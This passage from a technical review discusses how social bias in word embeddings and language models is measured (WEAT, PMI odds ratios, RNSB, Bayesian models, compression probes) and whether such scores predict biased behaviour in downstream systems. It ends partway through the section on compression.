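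WEAT still detected the associations in the repaired Google News embedding when Gonen and Goldberg used first names to represent gender. The p-values were 0 for career versus family words, 0.00016 for mathematics versus arts, and 0.0467 for science versus arts. A word can have a cosine of zero with the gender direction and still be closer to male names such as John, Paul and Mike than to female names, because male and female names also differ in other directions.

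Ethayarajh and colleagues explain why this should be expected. They prove that removing gender by projection can be equivalent to training on text in which every neutral word has the same co-occurrence statistic with both words of each gender pair. The proof relies on the assumptions behind RIPA. It also requires that the vectors keep their original lengths and that the projection remove every direction the pairs span, not only the first principal component. Even then, the guarantee covers only the pairs used. If "policewoman" and "policeman" differ in another way than "woman" and "man" do, a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still lean towards "policewoman".

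The clustering figure of 92.5% probably overstates how much information about gender itself survives, because words about motherhood or sport would cluster by topic in any useful embedding. The most female words included "bra", "mums" and "breastfeeding", and the most male included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". Gonen and Goldberg, however, see such topics as part of the danger. A program trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to favour words typical of men's résumés without using any explicitly gendered word, and they consider this a likelier route to discrimination than a word's closeness to "she". They did not build such a program, but their classifier recovered the original gender of nearly nine in ten words that had no component left along the gender direction.

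## Measures based on counts, classifiers and stated uncertainty

A difference between average cosines does not show how many occurrences in the text it is based on, or whether a few words in the lists account for most of it. Some researchers therefore count words directly, train a classifier on the vectors, or model the cosine of each word pair separately and state how uncertain the result is. Counts describe the text and the other two methods describe the embedding, but none of the three measures how a system treats people.

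### Counts and odds ratios

Under demanding assumptions, RIPA recovers from word vectors how much more often a word occurs near one group's words than near another's. Anyone who has the text can calculate this from counts instead. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, do so with a list of female words (A), a list of male words (B) and a target word C. Their measure is the difference between two PMIs, where p(C|A) is the share of C among the words near any word in A:

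PMI bias = PMI(A, C) − PMI(B, C) = log [p(C|A) / p(C|B)]

In English Wikipedia, "nurse" has a PMI bias of 1.317. This means that its share of the words near female words is e^1.317, or 3.73, times its share of the words near male words.

The counts also give a confidence interval. Suppose "nurse" appears in 30 of 10,000 windows around female words and in 10 of 10,000 windows around male words. The ratio of the two shares is 3. The odds are 30 to 9,970 and 10 to 9,990, so the odds ratio is (30 × 9,990) / (10 × 9,970), or about 3.01. The two ratios nearly agree because "nurse" is rare in both sets of windows, as almost any single word would be. Valentini and colleagues can therefore use the standard error that statisticians already have for the logarithm of an odds ratio:

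SE = √(1/30 + 1/10 + 1/9,970 + 1/9,990) = 0.365

The logarithm of 3.01 is 1.10, and 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.365 gives a 95% interval from 0.38 to 1.82, or about 1.5 to 6.2 as an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association, so these counts support a female association but leave its strength quite uncertain. With 3 windows in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, the odds ratio is the same but the interval runs from 0.3 to 29. With 300 in 100,000 and 100 in 100,000, it runs from 2.4 to 3.8.

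The formula treats co-occurrences as independent, but in real text they are not. A single biography of a nurse may supply ten of the 30 windows, and a sentence containing both "she" and "her" may count twice. The intervals should therefore be wider than calculated. Resampling whole documents would account for this dependence.

Valentini and colleagues tested whether counts and embeddings lead to similar conclusions. They trained GloVe and word2vec on Wikipedia and on film and television subtitles, and calculated PMI from the same texts. They then correlated each measure's female scores with the percentage of women in American occupations, the percentage of women among people with a given first name, and people's ratings of how feminine or masculine words are.

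| Text | Compared with | PMI | GloVe | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Women's share of occupations | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | Women's share of first names | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Gender ratings of words | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Subtitles | Women's share of occupations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Subtitles | Women's share of first names | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Subtitles | Gender ratings of words | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

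No method is consistently best, although PMI fell behind on the gender ratings when Valentini and colleagues gave less weight to words with uncertain scores. On Wikipedia, its correlation dropped to 0.44, while word2vec's rose to 0.66. But each method estimates uncertainty differently, so the weights differ and the weighted correlations are not directly comparable.

The significance tests disagreed much more than the correlations. For first names in Wikipedia, most PMI scores differed significantly from zero, but only one word2vec score did, even at the lenient 0.10 level. Valentini and colleagues tested the word2vec scores with a permutation test, which shuffles the female and male words between the two lists. Its p-value therefore reflects how much the result varies from one gender word to another. The odds ratio test used for the PMI scores reflects how much the counts might vary by chance.

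*On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* is too dismissive of the first kind of variation when it presents the second as the one that matters. PMI pools all the words on a list into one count, so common words such as "he" and "she" dominate it. A narrow interval therefore does not show that "man" and "woman" would lead to the same conclusion, and Zhang and colleagues found that changing the word pair often reverses the direction of a score. Calculating a separate odds ratio for each pair would reveal such reversals.

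Direct counts also need more data about each word. "Nurture" had a significant PMI bias in Wikipedia, but its rarer synonym "nourish" did not, and Valentini and colleagues could not tell whether "nourish" was neutral or too rare for a bias to be detected. They recommend counting synonyms and other forms of a word together. Embeddings partly solve this problem because synonyms have similar vectors. But PMI largely avoids the frequency distortion that affects cosines. In their 2022 study, Valentini and colleagues did find that PMI leaned slightly male for words of every frequency.

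### Occurring together and sharing contexts

In the subtitles, "evil" occurs more often near male words than near female words, but an embedding score for the same text indicates a female association. The results are compatible because PMI measures only how often words appear near each other (first-order co-occurrence), while cosines also reflect shared contexts (second-order co-occurrence). The embedding score does not show which contexts produced the female association.

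Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) argue in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* that shared contexts add irrelevant information to a gender score. "Nurse" is similar to "she" partly because both occur near "woman" and "girl", which a gender measure should pick up. But both also occur near "midwife", which is gender-neutral by definition, and "matron", which combines being female with being in charge of medical arrangements. When Rekabsaz and colleagues broke the cosine scores down by neighbouring word, "midwife", "matron" and "nursing" were among the five largest contributors for "nurse". The five largest for "captain" included "commanded", "quartermaster" and "Hugh".

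Whether "midwife" is "irrelevant" here is debatable. The score subtracts similarity to male words from similarity to female words, so "midwife" contributes only because it occurs near the two sets of words at different rates. It therefore carries information about gender in the text, but indirectly. "Nurse" then counts as female partly because it resembles another occupation associated with women.

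Raw counts would avoid this, but many related words never occur in the same window. Rekabsaz and colleagues therefore estimate first-order co-occurrence from a trained word2vec model. For "nurse" and "she", they take the probability that the model assigns to the pair being real neighbours. The association with a gender is the average of these probabilities over that gender's words, here 28 for each:

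association(w, Z) = (1/|Z|) × Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−w · u_c))

The sum runs over the words c in the list Z, and u_c is the neighbour vector of c. The bias is the female association minus the male one. If "nurse" had a dot product of 2 with "she" and 0 with "he", the probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.50, and the bias would be +0.38.

The estimates are smooth because the model cannot fit every count exactly. This smoothing reintroduces some influence from shared contexts, so the measure is less purely first-order than its name suggests.

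Rekabsaz and colleagues compared the measure with average cosine on Wikipedia text. The table shows how closely each one's ranking of occupations matches their ranking by percentage of women, for 40 occupations from the Department of Labor and 96 from the census. "Positive PMI" is a matrix of raw PMI values with the negative ones set to zero.

| Representation | Method | Labor data | Census data |
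|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Average cosine | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| word2vec | Smoothed first-order | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| GloVe | Average cosine | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| GloVe | Smoothed first-order | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Positive PMI | Average cosine | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Positive PMI | First-order | 0.59 | 0.64 |

First-order measures did better in five of these six comparisons, but the advantage is uncertain. With 40 occupations, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. In the subtitles that Valentini and colleagues used, word2vec cosines matched the occupation figures better than direct counts did (0.79 against 0.66). A closer match with the labour market also does not prove that a measure describes the text better. Librarians lean male in Wikipedia although most American librarians are women, so an accurate measure of Wikipedia should differ from the labour data for that occupation.

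Rekabsaz and colleagues also tested how the measures respond when the text changes. They copied the sentences in Wikipedia with the gender words swapped, so that "she" became "he" and vice versa, and added first half and then all of the copies to the original text. Both measures fell towards zero. After the first half was added, the first-order scores of gender-neutral occupations had changed by 0.044 on average and the cosine scores by 0.037. Rekabsaz and colleagues take this as a sign that the first-order measure is more sensitive, but the difference seems to be a matter of scale, because first-order scores are larger in general. Their average size across the whole vocabulary was 0.047, compared with 0.036 for cosine scores. Relative to these averages, the first-order scores changed by 0.94 and the cosine scores by 1.03.

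Shared contexts can also carry a stereotype that direct counts miss. Rekabsaz and colleagues give the example of the colour pink, which a text may link to girls through clothes. In a hypothetical shop catalogue, "pink" occurs 8 times near "dress" and 2 times near "truck". "Girl" occurs 9 times near "dress" and once near "truck", while "boy" occurs once near "dress" and 9 times near "truck". "Pink" never occurs near "girl" or "boy", so a direct count shows no association. But the cosine of the count vectors is 0.99 for "pink" and "girl" and only 0.35 for "pink" and "boy".

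Rekabsaz and colleagues accept that second-order co-occurrence may be better in such a case. They add that cosine would still mix relevant contexts with irrelevant ones, and they regard the right measure as an open question. Direct counts are also more easily skewed by phrases like "male nurse", which writers use because the combination is unusual. A large difference between a first-order and a cosine score is a good reason to read the passages that produced it.

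### Sentiment classifiers

WEAT compares two target sets at a time, which is awkward for nationalities or religions. Sweeney and Najafian (2019), in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, propose Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB), which can compare any number of groups. It has four steps:

1. Take a published list of positive and negative words and look up their vectors in the embedding.
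2. Train a logistic regression classifier on these vectors to estimate the probability that a word is negative.
3. Apply the classifier to words for the groups, such as "Mexican" and "Scottish", which should be neutral.
4. Divide each group's probability f by the total for all t groups, which gives shares p that add up to 1, and measure how far the shares are from equal.

The distance in the last step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For equal shares of 1/t, it is

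RNSB = Σ pᵢ log (t × pᵢ)

The score is zero when every group has the same probability and grows as the probabilities become more unequal. For national origin, Sweeney and Najafian obtained 0.62 for GloVe, 0.19 for word2vec and 0.01 for ConceptNet, an embedding that also draws on a database of general knowledge. For religion, the values were 0.37, 0.10 and 0.03.

RNSB is less directly connected to discrimination than Sweeney and Najafian suggest when they say that, unlike geometric measures, it has "a direct connection to discrimination". Its logistic regression classifier calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's vector, which is a dot product with a learned direction, and converts it to a probability. RNSB is therefore also a geometric measure, although its direction is learned from a large set of sentiment words rather than from a difference between two averages. The researcher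 trains the classifier on single words for the test, and a commercial program that rates whole reviews may use the same embedding quite differently.

Dividing by the total also hides how negative the predictions are. Two groups with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 have an RNSB of about 0.057, the same as two groups with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.40. A classifier that labels a word negative when its probability is above 0.5 would label only the 0.80 group negative.

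The divergence does not show which group comes off worse, either. If group 1 has a probability of 0.2 and group 2 has 0.6, the shares are 0.25 and 0.75 and the RNSB is 0.131. Exchanging the groups gives 0.131 again. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that an embedding with an overcorrected stereotype therefore simply looks heavily biased. For two sets of words, T₁ and T₂, they average the probabilities within each set and use

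signed RNSB = [f(T₂) − f(T₁)] / [f(T₁) + f(T₂)]

This gives +0.5 in the example and −0.5 when the groups are swapped. It also corrects a fault in an earlier extension of RNSB to sets of words. That extension calculated the divergence over all the individual words, so merging the sets did not change the result.

*Thy algorithm shalt not bear false witness* (2020), which compares methods for removing religious bias from embeddings, reports such a reversal. In word2vec, the classifier was most likely to rate words about Islam as negative, but after a repair method called Conceptor debiasing, it was least likely to do so. The RNSB score improved but did not reflect the change in order. *Digital Skin, Digital Bias* still uses the unsigned form, applying it to emoji with different skin tones, where the score alone cannot show whether darker or lighter tones receive the negative predictions. The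 score cannot have a sign when there are more than two groups, but researchers can report each group's probability beside it.

### What averaging hides

All the scores so far reduce many comparisons to one number. *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2024) examines what information is lost when WEAT and mean average cosine distance (MAC), Manzini and colleagues' measure for several groups, do this. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, so unrelated words should have a distance of about 1. MAC averages each group word's distances to the words in each stereotype list, then averages those averages. A value below 1 supposedly indicates bias.

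In an embedding of Reddit posts, the MAC for religion rose from 0.859 to 0.934 after a repair (p = 0.0000003). This rise does not by itself show that the repair largely removed a bias, because the 0.859 averages 165 distances between 15 religious words and 11 stereotype words, whether or not each pair matches a real stereotype. The distances include 0.52 for "muslim" and "uneducated", 1.12 for "quran" and "dirty", and 1.22 for "bible" and "cheap". MAC gives "jew" and "greedy", an antisemitic stereotype, the same weight as "quran" and "greedy", which is not a stereotype about Muslims.

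Manzini and colleagues had no control words to show what distance to expect without a stereotype. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added about 230 neutral words, such as "hamburger" and "ticket", and a list of words about ordinary human life, such as "breakfast" and "walk". The MAC of 0.859 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.141. Among pairs of a religious word and a neutral word, 44% had a cosine further from zero than that, so a single distance below 0.859 is no sign of a stereotype. This comparison does not show that 0.141 is an ordinary average, because averages vary less than single pairs.

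Averaging also affects WEAT's effect size. Suppose individual cosines vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.08. The average of eight cosines then has a standard deviation of 0.028, and a word score, which is the difference between two such averages, has a standard deviation of 0.04. If the mean word scores of two target sets differ by 0.04, the gap is one standard deviation of the word scores but only half a standard deviation of the cosines. Longer attribute lists would increase the effect size for the same gap.

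Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also argue that significance tests on averages produce false confidence, but this goes too far for WEAT. Its permutation test counts each target word once, however many cosines go into that word's score. When the target sets do not really differ, the test gives a p-value below 0.05 only about 5% of the time. However, it treats the attribute words as fixed, so it cannot show whether another list of pleasant words would produce the same result.

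Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model, in which every distance between two words is a separate observation. Each attribute word belongs to one of four categories for a given group word: its own stereotype, another group's stereotype, human life, or neutral. The model estimates an average distance for each group word and category, and assumes that these averages scatter around an overall average for the category:

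distance ~ Normal(average for this group word and category, σ)

average for this group word and category ~ Normal(overall average for the category, σ of the category)

The model's prior puts the overall averages near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the data narrow this to a range of plausible values. If a group word has only three or four distances in a category, the model pulls its average towards the overall one, which prevents a single odd pair from dominating. The model can still give different results for "Muslim" and "priest", which a single score would hide.

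The comparison between a word's own stereotype and another group's is closely related to WEAT. When the target sets are of equal size, WEAT's numerator is twice the difference between the average cosine of the stereotypical pairs and that of the counter-stereotypical pairs. The model therefore estimates much the same gap, but keeps it in units of cosine and gives its uncertainty. The table gives the results for Google News, GloVe and Reddit embeddings.

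| Word lists | Embeddings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | All three | Associated words are somewhat closer, but hardly closer than neutral words |
| Mathematics and arts, male and female | Reddit | No systematic difference |
| Religion | All three | A group's own stereotype is no closer than the others |
| Race | Google News, GloVe | A group's own stereotype is no closer than the others |
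| Race | Reddit | All stereotypes are closer than control words, with no clear difference between them |
| Gender | Reddit | Both genders' stereotypes are at about 0.6 and control words at about 0.9, with little difference between the stereotypes |

The conclusions drawn from MAC weaken most. In the Reddit embedding, male and female words were about equally close to both sets of occupations, so the low distances that seemed to link each gender with its own stereotypes probably reflect a general link between words for people and words for jobs. The success of the repair is also doubtful. For religion, the repair moved all four categories closer together, including words about human life that needed no repair, but left the relative distances for "muslim" unchanged. For gender, it mostly shifted both stereotypes together.

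The case against the WEAT results is weaker. Caliskan and colleagues found the association between mathematics and male terms in GloVe, but Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak tested it only on the Reddit embedding because the others lacked most of the words. The flower and insect test had an effect size of 1.50 in 2017, and a small gap in cosines does not undermine that result. People do find flowers more pleasant than insects, and this is among the strongest associations psychologists have measured. If even this association produces only a small gap, a small gap elsewhere does not show that an association is weak or absent.

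Wide intervals do not show that bias is absent either. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak mostly check whether the 89% intervals of two categories overlap, which they call a crude approximation. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the categories is well established, so an interval for the difference would be better. The model also has no term for individual attribute words. If "conservative" is close to all 15 religious words, the model treats this as 15 separate pieces of evidence, so some of the intervals may be too narrow.

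Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend longer word lists and control words, and advise against reducing bias to one number. If someone needs a single number, they suggest the average difference between stereotype words and words about human life, reported with its uncertainty. They argue that if a system behaved unfairly although their model found no clear bias in its embedding, the estimate could still be right, because a system's behaviour need not follow from the cosines of its word vectors.

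## Testing scores against the behaviour of trained systems

To test whether a system's behaviour follows from the cosines of its word vectors, researchers can calculate the bias score of an embedding, train a system that uses it, and measure how differently the system performs for different groups. Repeating this with many embeddings shows whether higher scores go with larger differences. Most evidence offered in support of bias scores does not come from tests of this kind.

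### Agreement with society and agreement with systems

Caliskan and colleagues compared an embedding with society and found a correlation of 0.90 between word scores and women's share of occupations. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, mention similar work by Garg and colleagues (2018), who trained embeddings on text from different decades and compared each decade's bias with social statistics.

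Friedman and colleagues trained a separate word2vec model on 2018 English tweets from each of 99 countries and 51 American regions, then projected themed word lists onto the direction from male to female words. In countries where government words were closer to the female end, women had more political power relative to men. A straight line accounted for 28% of the variation (R² = 0.28). In American regions where threat words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" were closer to the female end, women earned less relative to men (R² = 0.51). No random word list gave an R² above 0.09. The figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers used a fifth of the places both to select words from each list and to test them.

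Such agreement supports a claim about text or the society that produced it, although even a regional correlation can come from how common certain words are, as the study of name frequency in American tweets showed. It does not support a claim about how a system treats people, because no system makes a decision in the comparison. A correlation across occupations also cannot show which of two embeddings is more biased, because halving every word score in an embedding leaves its correlation with the labour statistics unchanged.

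A bias score supports a claim about how a system treats people only if it agrees with the system's errors or decisions. This agreement has to be tested across embeddings or models, because developers want to know which will lead to a less biased system.

### Embeddings made more and less biased

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no earlier study that had tested this for word embeddings. They trained embeddings with word2vec and with fastText, a related program that builds a word's vector partly from the character sequences in it. To get a wide range of bias, they altered the embeddings in two ways:

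- *Rebalancing the text.* Before training, they removed some stereotypical sentences, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to reduce bias. To increase it, they removed sentences that contradict a stereotype. They never removed as much as 5% of the text.
- *Moving the vectors.* After training, they applied Attract-Repel, an algorithm designed to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Treating "she" and "housekeeper" as antonyms and "she" and "analyst" as synonyms reduces bias, and the reverse increases it.

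Both methods were chosen because they change which words are neighbours. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that removing a gender direction leaves most neighbours in place, so doing that might lower the WEAT score without changing a system's behaviour.

Each embedding then went into a system that kept the vectors fixed during training. One system performed coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. It was tested on WinoBias, a set of paired sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone in a stereotypical or a counter-stereotypical occupation. The other systems detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. The English comparison was between tweets aimed at men and tweets aimed at women, while Spanish had separate comparisons for women and for migrants.

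Two gaps served as measures of biased behaviour. Precision is the share of a system's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. For hate speech, these are

precision = hateful tweets flagged / all tweets flagged

recall = hateful tweets flagged / all hateful tweets

A system satisfies predictive parity if its precision is the same for both groups, and equality of opportunity if its recall is the same. The paper's appendix gives a formula for predictive parity that instead requires equal false positive rates (the share of harmless tweets flagged), but the experiments used the gap in precision. Equal false positive rates do not guarantee equal precision. Suppose a detector finds 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones in both groups. If 500 of 1,000 tweets about one group are hateful, it flags 400 correctly and 50 wrongly,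 for a precision of 0.89. If only 100 of 1,000 tweets about the other group are hateful, it flags 80 correctly and 90 wrongly, for a precision of 0.47.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models and describe the correlations between WEAT and the gaps in words and scatter plots, without coefficients.

| Task | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | None |
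| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative correlation for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision in some conditions | Positive for recall, only with rebalanced text |

No correlation between WEAT scores and performance gaps held across all tasks, languages and embedding programs. English hate speech detection showed no correlation overall, but WEAT and the recall gap rose together when Attract-Repel had moved the vectors, and one rose as the other fell when the text had been rebalanced. The precision gap also depended on the embedding program, even when neither the vectors nor the text had been altered. With fastText, the English detector's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

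The title overstates the results, since WEAT did correlate with coreference bias in word2vec. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected the clearest relationship there, because career words appear in both WEAT and WinoBias. They suspect that fastText is less predictable because its words share character sequences, as "child" and "childish" do, so changing one word's vector also affects others.

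The hate-speech results are weaker evidence against the scores. The English WEAT lists compared male and female words with career and family, mathematics and arts, or science and arts. These associations have little to do with whether a tweet is hateful. The migrant test relied on personal names, which are rare in tweets because users write account names instead. The Spanish gender lists at least avoid a fault of earlier translations, in which almost all the nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine, like *ciencia* and *escultura*. Words that share a grammatical gender have more similar vectors, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used masculine and feminine pairs such as *científico* and *científica*.

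They conclude that WEAT should not be used to measure progress in removing bias from models but remains a good tool for describing human texts.

### Word lists drawn from the task

Katô and Miyao suspected that the correlations were missing because WEAT and the systems had been tested for different biases. An association between boys and mathematics, for example, differs from one between men and medicine. They repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the tasks. For coreference, the lists were the stereotypically male and female occupations in WinoBias, with "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used PMI to find words typical of hateful and harmless tweets and of tweets about each group, then selected from these by hand. They added a comparison between tweets that a language model classed as white-sounding and as African American-sounding.

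For each setting they produced 45 embeddings: the original, 20 from text rebalanced to different degrees, and 24 from Attract-Repel with different parameters. The table gives the range of rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, which combines the two.

| Task | Lists used for WEAT | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | From the task | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
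| Coreference, gender | Standard | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender | From the task | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech, race | From the task | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

The contrast for coreference was very large. Signed RNSB, the classifier-based score, also did better with the task's own lists, reaching 0.56 to 0.67, but the coreference gap still varied widely at similar RNSB values.

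Katô and Miyao attribute the contrast to matching the lists, but their design does not isolate the effect of matching, because they changed both the lists used to calculate WEAT and the lists used to alter the embeddings. The standard scores come from embeddings altered with expanded versions of the standard lists, and the matched scores come from embeddings altered with an expanded WinoBias list, so two of the four possible combinations of scoring and altering lists are missing.

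| Embeddings altered with | WEAT with standard lists | WEAT with WinoBias lists |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lists, expanded | −0.22 to 0.11 | No result |
| WinoBias lists, expanded | No result | 0.83 to 0.91 |

Altering the link between women and the arts may barely change the link between "she" and "secretary". The coreference gap would then vary mostly by chance, and even a perfectly matched score could predict little of it. Calculating WEAT with the WinoBias lists on the embeddings in the first row would settle this. A strong correlation with the coreference gap would show that the lists used for measurement make the difference.

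Using related word lists to alter embeddings and to test them can also create some of the correlation. Attract-Repel moves "he", "she" and the occupation words directly, WEAT measures the distances between those words, and WinoBias tests how the system links them. The alterations also spread the scores over an artificially wide range, which raises correlations. Suppose a system's gap is 0.1 plus 0.1 times its bias score, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with the gap is 0.89. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2, as they might among unaltered embeddings, the correlation falls to 0.37, even though the score has the same effect on the system.

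The experiment provides good evidence that changing the associations between occupations and pronouns caused a system to resolve pronouns differently. It provides much less evidence that WEAT could be used to pick the less biased of two ordinary embeddings.

Hate-speech detection gives weak correlations even with matched lists, but the pattern is more orderly than Katô and Miyao suggest. They reason that if an embedding links African American-sounding words with hateful ones, the detector will flag more tweets containing the former. It will then find more of the hateful tweets, which raises recall, but also flag more harmless ones, which lowers precision. The precision and recall gaps should therefore move in opposite directions, and the F1 gap should hardly move. They say the results do not match this prediction well, but the precision and recall correlations have the expected signs in all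 four settings (either program, for gender or race). Only one of the 12 hate-speech correlations is significant at the 5% level, so this could be chance, but it suggests a small effect rather than none.

A weaker relationship is plausible for hate speech detection, because the detector judges the whole tweet, and a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. WinoBias requires the system to link a pronoun to one of two occupations, which is closer to what WEAT measures.

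A WEAT score of zero does not guarantee equal treatment even in coreference, where the F1 gap was still about 0.1 at that score. Katô and Miyao warn against using WEAT as a substitute for WinoBias. The system's training data could account for some of the remaining gap. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov note in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) that the standard coreference training set has more male than female pronouns and more often refers to men by their profession. A system can learn from such examples regardless of what the embedding contains.

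### Contextual models of 2018 to 2021

Researchers soon extended these tests to contextual models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. These models are small by current standards, and developers usually adapted them to a task by fine-tuning, which changes their internal vectors. The results are therefore mainly of historical interest for systems built on current language models.

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) studied 19 models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. One of their intrinsic measures was the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), a version of WEAT that combines effect sizes from words in many contexts. They compared it with the false positive rates of toxicity and hate-speech detectors, and with the toxicity and sentiment of text the models generated. Then they replaced CEAT's pleasant and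 unpleasant words with words typical of non-toxic and toxic comments. The table gives the correlations across models before and after this change.

| Behaviour measured | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Hate-speech detection | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
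| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity or hate speech rose, and the ninth stayed the same. This supports part of Katô and Miyao's argument, and the comparison avoids the flaw in their design because it changed only the measuring words and kept the same models. However, most of the correlations remained weak. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 with 19 models, or about 0.58 with the 12 models that could generate suitable text. Only two of the nine, 0.91 and 0.49, are significant.

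Cao and colleagues correlated the variance of the scores across groups, and variance does not show which group is scored worst. If CEAT rates one religion as the most toxic and the detector makes most of its errors on another, the variances can still match. The measures of behaviour were also unstable. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes generated text more random, from 0.5 to 1.0 increased the share of negative sentences from GPT-2 from 4.6% to 15.6%. No bias score computed from the model's vectors could have predicted that change, because temperature does not alter the vectors for a given text.

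The result also depends on how researchers extract a vector from a contextual model. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) inserted words into templates that were supposed to add no meaning. When the vector came from BERT's sentence marker, the bias scores from "There is the …" and "The … is there" were slightly negatively correlated. Using the vector of the inserted word itself gave more consistent scores. Scores from a WEAT variant that does this also correlated strongly with gender gaps in a system that predicts people's occupations from their biographies. But that comparison covered only five models, too few for even a correlation of 0.87 to be significant. Delobelle and colleagues advise against measures based on embeddings, yet they also recommend this variant if researchers test the finished system as well.

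### How much bias survives fine-tuning

Comparing different models does not show whether their internal associations cause the bias in a finished system. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) changed the associations in one model, RoBERTa, and then fine-tuned it for two tasks. These were predicting which of 28 occupations a person has from an online biography with the pronouns removed, and detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. They measured the associations from the model's outputs rather than with cosines. For occupations, they compared the probabilities RoBERTa gave to sentences like "She is a nurse" and "He is a nurse". For toxicity, they measured how negative its completions were for sentences about groups such as Muslims or gay people.

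Before any changes, the associations correlated with the later errors (0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms). If the associations caused the errors, reducing them should have reduced the errors too. But subtracting the gender directions from RoBERTa's embeddings reduced its pronoun associations and left the occupation classifier almost unchanged. Surgeons referred to as "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as surgeons referred to as "she".

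In a regression, the ratio of women's recall to men's was more strongly related to the fine-tuning data than to the pronoun association. Reducing the association by 0.3, about as much as the repair did for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio. When the share of an occupation's biographies that used "she" was 10% higher, the ratio was 6.5% higher.

When Steed and colleagues balanced the data so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the pattern of errors hardly changed. They suggest that the share of women stands in for something deeper, such as the contexts in which the words appear. Pre-training (a model's initial training on general text) also mattered. After they removed every comment mentioning an identity term from the toxicity data, the pre-trained model's pattern of bias still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, compared with 0.09 for a model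 without pre-training. The pre-trained model had apparently learned from the web that words like "gay" often appear in abuse, and it used this when the task's own data contained no examples.

The failed repair is also a limited test, because RoBERTa, like the static embeddings that Gonen and Goldberg examined, may keep much of its gender information after such a repair. In *The Birth of Bias* (2022), which studied an older kind of language model called an LSTM, changing the gender bias in the input embeddings did affect bias in the model's later behaviour. Changing the vectors can therefore change behaviour, but during fine-tuning a model may relearn what the repair removed. Systems that rely on prompts skip fine-tuning, and *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports results for them that contrast with those for fine-tuned systems.

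### Compression as an alternative to cosines

Orgad and colleagues worked in the opposite direction. They reduced the bias of finished systems by changing the fine-tuning data, and then checked which internal measure registered the change. Besides CEAT, they used compression, which measures how easily a classifier can extract gender from a model's vectors. The calculation has four steps:

1. Collect vectors from the model, each with a gender label, and divide them into portions.
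2. Train a small classifier, called a probe, on the first portion and use it to predict the labels in the next.
3. Charge −log₂ p bits for each label, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. Add this portion to the training data and repeat.
4. Divide the cost of guessing, which is 1 bit per label for two genders, by the total cost.

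For example, if 1,000 labels take 250 bits to encode, the compression is 4. A probe that learns to predict gender well from few examples saves bits on every later portion of the data, which raises the model's score.

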